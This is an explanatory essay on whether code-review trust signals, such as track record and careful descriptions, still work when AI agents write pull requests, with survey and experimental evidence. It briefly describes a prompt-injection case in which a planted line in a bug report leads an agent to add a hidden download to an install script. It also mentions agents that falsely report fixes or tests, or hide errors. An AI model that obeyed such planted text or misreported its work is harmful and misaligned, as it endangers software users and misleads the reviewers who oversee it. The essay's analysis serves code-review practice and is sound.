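# Whether Trust Signals for Human Code Contributors Work for AI Agents

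## How pull requests are reviewed and who now writes them

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project's code, which the author submits for review before it becomes part of the project. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, use pull requests to accept work from outsiders. Software companies and AI laboratories use them internally so that someone other than the author reviews a change before it goes live.

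Reviewers rarely check every line of a pull request with equal care. They also judge the author by whether they recognise the name, whether earlier work held up, and whether the change looks careful. A trust signal is a fact of this kind, from which a reviewer infers something they can't see directly, such as skill or good faith. A trust heuristic is the habit of letting such signals decide how closely to check a change. People formed these habits while reviewing other people, and it is unclear how many still make sense now that AI systems draft a large share of pull requests. Evidence that reviewers use a signal does not show that they should, because they may keep relying on it after it has stopped predicting good work or become easy to fake.

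### From submission to merge

Suppose a developer finds that an open-source library she uses misreads dates in leap years. She doesn't have permission to change the library, but she can copy it. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) describes the steps that follow. She fixes the bug in her copy, called a fork, and opens a pull request, which asks the project to accept her changes. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, shows the differences between the two versions, with space beside them for discussion.

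Many projects then run automated tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The test results matter a good deal to whether a pull request is accepted. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) modelled the decisions on 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects. Where a project used automated testing, the share of failed runs accounted for 18% of the variation the model explained. But a pass shows only that the code does what the tests check. If no test covers 29 February, the leap-year fix could be wrong and still pass.

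Next, a reviewer reads the change and may ask for corrections. The developer adds them to the same pull request, and the reviewer looks again. The maintainers then decide whether to accept the change. Only they hold merge rights, the technical permission to add new code to the project's main version. In small projects, one person often both reviews and decides, and sometimes that person is also the author. In Zhang and colleagues' data, submitters decided 43.6% of the pull requests themselves, mostly core members putting their own work through the standard process.

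### Why reviewers ration attention

Popular projects receive more code than their maintainers can read closely. *Effect of Technical and Social Factors on Pull Request Quality* (Dey and Mockus, 2020) examined 470,925 pull requests to widely used packages in NPM, a large public collection of JavaScript code. About 79,000 people wrote them, and 3,633 people decided whether to accept them, an average of about 130 each. In 42% of cases, the contributor had never had a change accepted in that project before, so the maintainer often knew little about them.

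Reviewers read few pull requests closely. Gousios and colleagues examined 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects and found comments on specific lines of code in only 12% of them. Pull requests with such comments took a median of 45 hours to merge, compared with about five hours for the rest, presumably in part because harder changes attract more comments. Maintainers merged 30% of accepted pull requests within an hour. These quick merges were not necessarily careless, since the median pull request changed only 20 lines.

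Reviewers decide what to check closely based partly on who wrote the code. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, suggest that a maintainer may assume a familiar developer has already run the tests and knows the project's style conventions, and so may skip those checks. The maintainer would inspect an unknown developer's code in full. The researchers also note that a less thorough review is less likely to find a flaw.

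### What moves the decision besides the code

Tsay and colleagues modelled 659,501 pull requests from 12,482 projects. Social connection had the largest effect in their model. The odds of acceptance were 2.87 times as high when the submitter followed the deciding maintainer on GitHub (subscribed to updates about that person's activity). Including tests raised the odds by a factor of only 1.17.

Dey and Mockus warn that odds ratios can overstate an effect when the outcome is common, as it was here. About 72% of the pull requests in the sample were accepted, which means the odds were roughly 2.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.87 raises the chance of acceptance to about 88%, a substantial gain but much smaller than "nearly three times" suggests. The causation may also be reversed in some cases, because a submitter could have started following a maintainer after the maintainer accepted the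 work.

Tsay and colleagues consider a history of taking part in a project's discussions and bug reports a more trustworthy signal than following someone, because it takes real work rather than one click. Their results fit this view, since long discussions were usually associated with rejection, but this association almost disappeared for submitters with a lot of prior involvement.

Dey and Mockus tested 17 measures on their NPM data and found that 15 mattered for acceptance. The exceptions were both technical measures, the number of deleted lines and whether the description mentioned test code. An earlier accepted change in the same project roughly doubled the odds of acceptance, but this personal connection ranked fairly low as a predictor. The strongest predictor was how long the pull request stayed open, which a reviewer cannot know at the start. Next came how many pull requests the project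 received and what fraction it accepted, so the choice of project seems to matter more than the author's identity.

Gousios and colleagues also found that an author's track record had little bearing on whether a change was merged, though it was strongly related to how quickly. The best predictor of a merge was whether the change touched code that others had recently worked on. Zhang and colleagues also found that core membership no longer had a detectable effect on acceptance once they excluded pull requests that submitters had decided on themselves. Some of the advantage core members have in pooled data may therefore come from deciding on their own pull requests.

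Pull requests are usually rejected for reasons other than bad code. Gousios and colleagues read 350 pull requests that their software had classed as unmerged and found that 13% failed because the implementation was faulty or substandard. Another 53% failed because other work had overtaken them, the project did not want the change, or the author had not followed the project's procedures. The remaining pull requests had either been merged (19%) or had no discernible reason for rejection (15%). Without those two groups, bad code accounts for about 20% of rejections.

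The acceptance studies all measure whether maintainers accepted the code, not whether it later worked. If maintainers are more lenient with contributors they know, those contributors will have high acceptance rates whatever the quality of their work, and a good track record will predict acceptance partly because it sways reviewers. The studies are therefore decent evidence that reviewers respond to who the author is, but weak evidence that they are right to, and the studies disagree about how strong the response is.

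### Informative, biased or both

Experiments that hold the code constant can separate the two possibilities. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code and randomly varied whether the stated author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The engineers rated the code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the stated author was junior. The gap was modest, about 0.15 standard deviations for ratings of the code and 0.18 for ratings of the author's competence, and reviewers left as many comments for juniors as for seniors. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the code ratings.

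Since the code was identical, that gap is bias. Seniority can still be informative in ordinary work, where senior engineers may well write better code. Butler and colleagues compared their result with an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting heavy pushback. They estimate that bias could account for roughly a third of that difference. The rest could reflect better code or different tasks. The estimate is rough because it compares questionnaire ratings with behaviour in real reviews.

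Gender is not an obviously informative cue. In *Gender differences and bias in open source* (2017), Terrell and colleagues linked GitHub accounts to social media profiles on which people had stated their gender. Overall, maintainers accepted 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. But among outsiders to a project, women whose profiles made their gender apparent had an acceptance rate 12.0% lower than women with gender-neutral profiles. The corresponding drop for men was 3.8%.

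The 12.0% figure probably overstates the bias. It compares two different groups of women, those with identifiable profiles and those with neutral ones. Identifiable men also did worse than men with neutral profiles, which suggests that the two kinds of profile differ in more than whether they show gender. When Terrell and colleagues matched pull requests on size, experience and other measurable features, identifiable men outside the project had an acceptance rate 1.2% higher than identifiable women. They found no significant gap among people with neutral profiles, so the bias looks real but small.

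Reviewers may not know which cues they take in. Ford, Behroozi and colleagues, in *Beyond the Code Itself* (2019), tracked the eyes of 42 people from an advanced computer science course as they reviewed a mock pull request and its author's profile page. The researchers analysed the gaze of 20 of them, who on average spent 57% of their viewing time on the code, 32% on technical background such as past contributions, and 10% on social details. All 20 looked at the author's profile picture. When asked afterwards what they had considered, one of the 42 participants (2%) mentioned it. Looking at the picture doesn't mean it influenced their decisions, and students reviewing a toy game may behave differently from maintainers. Even so, the result is a reason for some caution about reviewers' own accounts of what they rely on.

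### Who now writes pull requests

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and can open pull requests. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its task. Agents can enter the process in several ways, and the differences affect what a reviewer can infer from the name on a change. The leap-year bug could reach the maintainers in any of these forms:

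- A human uses AI as a tool. The developer writes the fix with an AI system suggesting some of the lines. She reads the result, understands it and submits it as her own. Butler and colleagues tested this arrangement, and they distinguish it from autonomous work because the human remains accountable for the code.

- A human submits an agent's work. The developer hands the bug report to a coding agent, which writes the fix, runs the tests and drafts the description. She opens the pull request from her own account. The maintainers see her name and her history, but nothing on the page need reveal whether she read the code.

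- An agent acts under its own account. It picks up the bug report, makes the change and opens the pull request itself. Behind it may stand the project's own maintainers, a company or a stranger.

- An agent follows a third party's text. Somebody has added a line to the bug report telling AI systems to insert an extra download into the library's installation script, and the agent does so while fixing the dates. This is prompt injection: text placed where an AI system will read it, which the system then follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. It can happen whether the pull request comes from a person's account or the agent's own, and the operator may be entirely honest and unaware of it.

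An agent can also be wrong without anyone interfering. It may report that it has fixed the bug when the fix fails on some dates. How much a reviewer should trust such a report depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely an author's confidence matches how often the author is right. For example, a well-calibrated author is right in 90% of the cases where they are 90% sure.

The number of AI-authored pull requests, those whose code an AI system substantially produced, has grown very quickly. GitHub released its latest figures in October with its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) that agents drafted about 110 million pull requests in September 2026, roughly six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to above 40%. These figures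 imply that the monthly total, human and AI, more than doubled in those six months. A person may have rewritten an agent's first draft before submitting it, so the figures don't exactly measure AI authorship, but reviewers have more to read either way.

Much of this work is hard to recognise from outside. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled the 1,805 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found visible signs of an agent on 21%, about half the share GitHub reports. The sample is small and the two counts may cover different sets of projects, but some of the difference is probably unlabelled agent work. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 83% of the 214 million commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests that Amplifying could attribute to an agent. The units vary between agents, and such counts overrepresent products that sign their output by default. Still,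 many accounts with separate names and histories are likely submitting code from the same few models.

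## What makes a trust signal reliable

A maintainer who merges a stranger's leap-year fix makes the library's users vulnerable to any mistakes in it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to accept this kind of vulnerability by depending on someone for something important, whether or not one can monitor them. In this theory, trust depends on beliefs about the other party, and those beliefs may be wrong. A trust signal is useful to the extent that it makes them more accurate.

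### What reviewers infer about people

Earlier theories listed up to ten characteristics of a trustworthy person, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. For the leap-year fix, a maintainer would want to know whether the developer understands date arithmetic, whether she wants the library to work well for its users, and whether she would admit to not having run the tests.

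A lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues don't say how low each can fall before that happens. Evidence of ability alone can mislead, since a skilled developer who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into the software) is more dangerous than a clumsy one.

Predictability isn't enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news. Employees can predict this, so they keep bad news to themselves. Consistency is one of the easier things to measure about coding agents, but an agent could consistently hide errors.

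Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have had little chance to learn about each other's benevolence. They offer this as a proposition to test. If it is right, it applies to much of open source, where maintainers often deal with people whose work they have never accepted.

### What changes when the author is a machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. It describes three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine, and matches each to one of Mayer and colleagues' factors.

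| Trust in a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in a machine (Lee and See) | What a reviewer might ask about an agent's leap-year fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | How often do this agent's date fixes work? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Did it run the tests, or only report that it had? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | Whose goals was it serving when it wrote this change? |

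The match is weakest for purpose. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers. An autopilot's designers fix its fairly narrow purpose in advance. A coding agent also takes instructions from its operator, and sometimes from text that an outsider has planted, so knowing why a company built it is much less useful for predicting what it will do.

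Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A maintainer may distrust a change but merge it because a release is due that night. Another may trust the author completely and still read every line because the project requires it. Merge rates are therefore an imperfect measure of trust.

People can also trust a machine more than its abilities justify. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See recommend trust that is specific to a function and a time. In code review, an agent's success with date fixes should therefore count for little when it changes password handling, or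 after its developer has replaced the underlying model.

People seem to decide whether to rely on machines somewhat differently from how they decide whether to rely on each other. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to hand over control when participants thought the recipient was a machine, possibly because they felt solely responsible for a machine's results but felt they shared responsibility with a person.

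People often trust each other's performance first, after observing it, and only later trust each other's motives. The order can reverse with automation. Operators who had read a description of a system's purpose started out with high trust in that purpose. A reviewer might likewise base their initial trust in an agent on the vendor's description, before seeing any of its work.

### Trusting and merely relying

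Many philosophers think that trust involves more than expecting good results. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes customers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in their local shop. They may keep buying there because they have no alternative, or because they expect the owner to protect his profits. Baier argues that they then rely on the shop without trusting it, because trusting someone means relying on that person's good will.

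Relying on someone differs from trusting them in how people may reasonably react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier observes that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Trust, she writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later philosophers ignored the words "or at least let down" and came to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. The milder reaction fits code review better, because a maintainer would probably feel let down by a careless patch from a regular contributor and betrayed only by sabotage.

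Later philosophers have questioned whether trust should be defined in terms of good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the main objections. People seem able to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Richard Holton proposes that trusting someone means treating them as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley proposes that it means believing they have a commitment and will meet it, whatever their motive.

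Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest: a trustworthy person takes the other party's interests into account because they want the relationship to continue. Critics reply that this describes only reliability. A sexist employer might treat his female employees well only to keep them around for his fantasies, and they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. Other theories drop the distinction between trust and reliance, so all that matters is whether the risk of depending on someone is low.

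This last approach covers most of what matters to a maintainer deciding how closely to read a change, who first needs to know how likely the change is to be sound. But motives still help predict behaviour. Mayer and colleagues note that a person may behave well only because strong controls are in place, in which case nobody should expect the good behaviour to continue once the controls are gone.

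### Whether anyone can trust an AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, judge it competent and be vulnerable to its errors. But in his view, it cannot act from good will because it feels nothing towards those who depend on it, and it cannot break a commitment as a person can because it cannot bear responsibility. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy would take responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. People can still trust those developers and users, and their companies.

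Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people can extend a kind of "quasi-trust" to machines that appear to them as social beings. Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue that people can trust whole networks of humans and machines. Ryan replies that this confuses trust with reliance, since eBay's customers may trust the company but only rely on its software.

His argument covers only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative in 2020. Today's coding agents handle a much wider range of work, but that alone doesn't refute his argument, which depends on feeling and responsibility rather than on how many tasks a system can perform.

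In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that calling a system honest or dishonest treats it as something one could trust, and hence as a person. A developer who claims that an AI is safe because it is only a tool should therefore talk about its reliability, not its honesty. They take no position on whether an AI could be a person. They also cite Simion and Kelp (2023), who disagree and hold that an artefact can be trustworthy by fulfilling the norms that its functions give it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the required sense.

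Software researchers often use "trust" in a less demanding sense. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats it as a judgement, in a particular context, about whether relying on another actor is warranted. This sense applies to agents regardless of how the philosophical dispute is resolved. It also covers agents that build on each other's output, sometimes with little checking between stages, so a reviewer may need to assess those earlier agents as well as the one that opened the pull request.

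A reviewer can therefore set the dispute aside when judging performance. The dispute matters when a trust heuristic depends on good will, guilt or blame, because the reason the heuristic works for people may not apply to an agent.

### Why a signal must cost bad authors more

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can separate good from bad when an observer can't tell them apart directly. Suppose some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and education doesn't make any of them more productive. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, perhaps because they find it harder, and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

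The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 on education to gain 1, so only the more productive workers, who spend 0.75 for the same gain, get the qualification. It therefore identifies the more productive workers, even though their education taught them nothing useful. But if the less productive workers could also get it for 0.75, everyone would, and it would no longer show who is more productive.

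A trust signal's reliability depends more on how much its cost differs between good and bad authors than on how high the cost is. A submission fee that was the same for every author would not separate good work from bad unless the bad authors had less to gain.

A careful description of a pull request has traditionally met Spence's condition reasonably well, because a developer has to understand a bug to explain it clearly. Explaining why a library misreads 29 February, for example, is harder for someone whose fix is a guess. A language model can write a fluent explanation with little effort whether or not the fix is a guess. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies signalling theory to AI-authored pull requests and lists descriptions, evidence of testing and responsiveness to questions as possible signals. The researchers used the theory to interpret survey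 answers they had already collected, so the study doesn't test whether these signals predict good work.

### A worked example

A hypothetical project receives 200 pull requests, 100 good and 100 bad. Careful descriptions are hard to fake at first, but they later become easy to fake, and many more of the bad pull requests have them.

| | Good changes with a careful description | Bad changes with a careful description | Chance that a change with one is good | Chance that a change without one is good |
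|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to fake | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Cheap to fake | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 52% | 44% |

Seeing a signal multiplies the odds that a submission is good by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the signal is among good submissions divided by how common it is among bad ones. The odds here start at 1 to 1. In the first case, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the submission is good. In the second, the ratio is 80/75, or about 1.07, so the chance is about 52%.

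Good authors behave the same way in both cases, but bad authors write careful descriptions more often in the second. If a reviewer goes on skimming every change that has a careful description, the share of bad changes among those skimmed rises from 20% to 48%. The reviewer would still be right that good contributors write careful descriptions, which may be one reason the habit survives after it stops being useful.

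How much reviewers can trust a submission also depends on what share of all submissions are good. If only one in five were good, even the hard-to-fake description would raise the chance of good work to just 50%. A large increase in poor submissions can therefore make it unsafe for reviewers to rely on a signal as they used to, even if the signal is as strong as before.

### Four conditions

The likelihood ratio measures how well a signal predicts good work today. Whether the signal will keep predicting good work depends on what prevents bad authors from acquiring it and whether evidence about past work still applies to the next change.

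The first is **a lasting identity**. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to an identifiable party, and a reviewer can use an author's past only if the same author is responsible for the new change. If people can abandon a bad name and open a new account for free, a clean record is weak evidence of good past behavior. With an agent, it may be unclear who or what the author is, since the account, the model and the operator can each change independently.

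A reliable signal also requires **effort that is hard to fake**, which is Spence's condition. Reviewers need to judge that effort by the tools authors have now, because a signal that took a day of skilled work in 2020 may take a minute today.

Reviewers also need the author to have **a stable disposition**, meaning that whatever produced the author's earlier behaviour still shapes what they do now. People's skills and values usually change slowly, although ability in one area may not carry over to another. An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on the text it reads. Prompt injection is the extreme case, because the same model under the same account may do careful work and then follow a stranger's instructions later the same day.

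The last condition is **exposure to consequences**. An author who will suffer if a change fails has a reason to check it. Baier would call depending on this motive reliance rather than trust, but reliance is often enough for a maintainer. Exposure can also make an easily typed claim such as "I ran the tests" informative, because a false claim is riskier for someone who expects to be caught and has a reputation to lose. An agent has no job or income at risk. Its operator may have something at risk, but only if reviewers can find out who the operator is and the operator cares about the outcome.

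Signals differ in which of these conditions they need. A careful description is informative mainly because it takes effort to write, so it can be useful even from an anonymous author. A track record is of little use unless the contributor has a lasting identity and a stable disposition. Testing a signal means working out which conditions made it informative about people, then checking whether they hold for the agent or for someone who takes responsibility for it.

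### The case for judging only the code

Reviewers could do without trust signals by ignoring the author and judging a pull request on its code alone. The argument for this is that the code affects users and the author's reputation does not. This approach would treat newcomers and established contributors alike and leave no room for bias about an author's seniority or gender. It would also make many questions about AI authorship unnecessary, because a correct leap-year fix is correct whether a person or an AI wrote it.

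Reviewers cannot verify everything. Even a careful reader can miss a flaw that the tests don't cover, particularly one that an attacker has hidden. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes even the review of human work as judgement under incomplete information and limited time. Because reviewers can't read everything closely, they have to choose what to read, and signals can help them choose better.

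Suppose reviewers in the illustrative project can read only 100 of the 200 pull requests closely, and that close reading catches every bad change. If they choose at random, they catch about 50 of the 100 bad changes. If careful descriptions are hard to fake, they can read the 100 submissions without one and catch 80, which is about 30 more than by choosing at random. If descriptions are easy to fake, only 45 submissions lack one, and 25 of those are bad. Reading those 45 and a random 55 of the rest catches about 52 bad changes, only about two more than choosing at random.

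Defenders of the code-only view can answer that reviewers, instead of choosing at random, could prioritize large changes, or any that touch passwords or installation scripts, without knowing who wrote them. This is a good answer, and it gets stronger as automated checking improves and reviewers leave less code unread. Where developers can state exactly what a program should do, a computer-checked proof may establish that the code does it, though someone still has to judge whether they specified the right thing.

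However, some relevant facts are not in the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, argues that a correct change can still be hard to review if it lacks a rationale or someone accountable for maintaining it. For example, two identical leap-year fixes could differ in value to the project if only one of their authors will return to repair the fix when a new calendar format breaks it. The code-only view is therefore more convincing as a rule for judging whether a change is correct than for deciding which changes to read first or which ones to take on maintaining.

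## How reviewers judge changes they believe an AI wrote

Most reviewers say they trust a change less when they believe an AI wrote it, but how they act is less clear. When researchers keep the code the same and change only the stated author, an AI label usually makes little or no difference. On GitHub, the person who ran an agent is often the only person known to have looked at its work before it is merged.

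### What reviewers say

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. This let the researchers compare answers from the same person, so that differences in strictness between respondents would not be mistaken for differences between human and AI work. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests.

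Respondents rated how much they initially trusted the submitted code to be correct, on a scale from very low to very high. Of these respondents, 64.9% trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted them equally and 10.9% trusted them more. The median drop was one point. The gap was slightly smaller among respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored work, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance.

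Respondents also said they base their trust in human and AI work on different things. For human work, 77.9% consider the author's track record and 59.6% the author's experience. For AI work, 57.5% consider the operator's expertise and 32.3% the reputation of the AI tool. They seem to care more about who is running the agent than about which agent it is. But the questionnaire offered track record as an option only for human authors, so it doesn't show how many reviewers would use an operator's or an agent's track record if they could.

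Reviewers could choose change size in both cases, and the share who did rose from 45.0% for human work to 57.7% for AI work. This makes sense if reviewers trust the author less, since a small change is easier to check in full.

The survey also asked what reviewers need to see before they approve a change, and how they check it:

| What respondents reported | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
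| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve in that situation, but document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
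| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Blocking more than doubled, even though the question described a part of the change that was probably not wrong. Respondents run or inspect tests more often for AI work but are less likely to consider them sufficient, possibly because the agent may have written the tests too. If an agent wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, for example, its date fix and its tests may both contain that error, and the tests will pass. Some respondents complained that AI-generated tests were superficial.

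Overall, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes. But they didn't report using more methods to check difficult logic; they averaged 2.90 methods for AI work and 3.03 for human work. For AI work, they said they rely less on asking for clarification and more on running the code themselves.

Of the 225 people who answered an open question about approving AI-authored changes, 158 described it as harder than approving human ones. The most common reason, given by 40.5% of those 158, was that the AI lacks knowledge of the wider project. Almost 30% mentioned unclear intent, a similar share the lack of an accountable author, and 29.1% code that looks right but isn't.

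Rahman and colleagues recruited respondents through public email addresses and LinkedIn, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also asked about human and AI work side by side, which made its purpose obvious and may have exaggerated the differences, although respondents could always report no difference. The researchers treat the results as reported judgements, not as measurements of how authorship affects real reviews.

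### When only the label changes

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues asked 37 computer science students to review 60 small pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. They labeled each pull request as the work of a man, a woman or an automated repair tool, although human programmers had written all the code. Different students saw the same code under different labels. Students accepted 78.0% of the pull requests with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's.

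The researchers report a bias against machines, but it is small. Most of the variation in acceptance rates comes from the higher rate for women. The gap between machines and men is less than two percentage points, which could easily arise by chance with fewer than 600 decisions per label. The repair tools of the time also had little in common with today's coding agents, and attitudes to them were mixed. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, a 2020 eye-tracking study by Bertram, Hong and colleagues, found that participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

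A larger experiment found a clearer penalty for engineers who used AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and said that another engineer had written it either with or without AI. Participants rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, and the drop was about twice as large for women as for men. Ratings of the code did not differ significantly, so reviewers may still accept code from an engineer they think less of for using AI.

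In the Microsoft experiment that found a bias against junior engineers, Butler and colleagues also tested for this penalty and did not find it. They disclosed AI use in the commit message, a short note that accompanies a saved change. Disclosure lowered ratings of the author's competence by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was narrow enough to exclude a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The same engineers did respond to a seniority label, so the experiment could detect some kinds of bias.

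Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the disclosure, which would make any penalty look smaller. Butler and colleagues didn't ask them whether they had noticed it. In written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews of code with an AI disclosure, compared with 7 of 236 reviews of code without one. So at least some noticed the disclosure, but it is unclear how many.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people accept code, not just how they rate it. The 385 participants decided whether to accept a suggested revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. If this holds in practice, projects worried about reviewers missing mistakes might gain more from asking for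 simpler changes than from labelling AI work.

### Why the survey and the experiments disagree

The survey and the experiments measure different things, so both could be right. Survey respondents compared human and AI-authored pull requests in general, and they may have found the AI-authored ones larger or worse. The experiments removed those differences by using identical code. Someone who generally distrusts AI work could still judge a particular AI-written change fairly after reading it.

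Initial trust should also matter less when the reviewer can read the whole change, as with the pull requests in Huang and colleagues' study, which averaged about nine lines of code. It should matter more for a change of 2,000 lines. But length can't be the full explanation, because seniority still influenced the Microsoft engineers when they reviewed short pieces of code.

Reviewers may also describe their own habits inaccurately. Only four of the 37 students in Huang and colleagues' experiment said they would consider whether a person or a machine had produced a change. Yet when the researchers asked them to compare human and machine changes, 23 of their remarks called the machine's changes worse and eight called them better.

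Reviewers' comments on real pull requests only partly support what reviewers say in the survey. If agents lack knowledge of the wider project, reviewers should often have to point them to existing code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the change, such as a function the author could have used. Such comments were more common in larger projects, as they were among human pull requests in the same projects, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. The method misses many such references, though, and many of the agents worked through the account of a developer who knew the project and could have corrected them before anyone else saw the change.

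Some evidence suggests that reviewers put more effort into AI-generated code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That difference is much smaller than the survey answers suggest.

Familiarity with AI could explain why Acar and colleagues found a competence penalty and Butler and colleagues did not. Butler and colleagues report that the penalty in the earlier experiment came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among non-adopters and 0.02 among adopters. Only 41% of the engineers in that experiment had adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code.

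This explanation fits the survey less well, because respondents who had reviewed many AI-authored pull requests distrusted them almost as much as those who had reviewed few. But reviewing AI work is different from using AI, and a maintainer may have seen many AI-authored pull requests only because strangers keep sending bad ones.

Reviewers may also react differently to a person who uses AI as a tool than to an agent that works on its own. The Microsoft disclosure named a human author who remained responsible for the code, while the survey was about code that an AI had mostly produced. If reviewers mainly want someone to answer for a change, they should worry more about the agent. But Butler and colleagues describe experiments by Schilke and Reimann, outside software, in which people trusted an autonomous AI more than a human who disclosed using AI for the same task. It is therefore hard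 to say whether reviewers would distrust the agent or the person more.

So far, these experiments suggest that an AI label alone has little influence on how experienced AI users judge a short piece of code. They are much weaker evidence about long changes from unknown operators, because none of them had professional maintainers review a full-sized pull request from an autonomous agent, which is probably what many survey respondents had in mind.

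### Who merges agents' work

Public records show what happens to real pull requests, but not what reviewers were thinking. Most of the studies use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. Its subset of popular projects contains 33,596 agent pull requests, about 65% of them from OpenAI's Codex and about 1% from Claude Code. However, Claude Code accounts for most of the visible agent activity in Amplifying's 2026 figures. The studies mainly use 2025 versions of the dataset, so they describe agents built on models that are now several generations old.

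Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, modelled whether projects merged the pull requests in this dataset. They used 64 features, including the size of the change, its description and facts about the submitter. They measured the importance of each group of features by how much explanatory power the model lost without it. By this measure, facts about the submitter accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agent pull requests.

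The submitter's importance in these models seems to come mostly from people accepting their own submissions, so it doesn't show that reviewers care even more about reputation when an agent wrote the code. One of the facts about the submitter was whether the same account also merged the pull request. When it did, the odds of merging were about 219 times as high for human pull requests and 5,419 times as high for agent pull requests. Submitters merged 57.6% of the successful human pull requests and 77.5% of the successful agent ones themselves.

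People who merge their own submissions may still have checked them. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix the leap-year bug, reads the result carefully and merges it from her own account. A human has then checked the agent's code, but the data would look the same if she had merged it without reading it.

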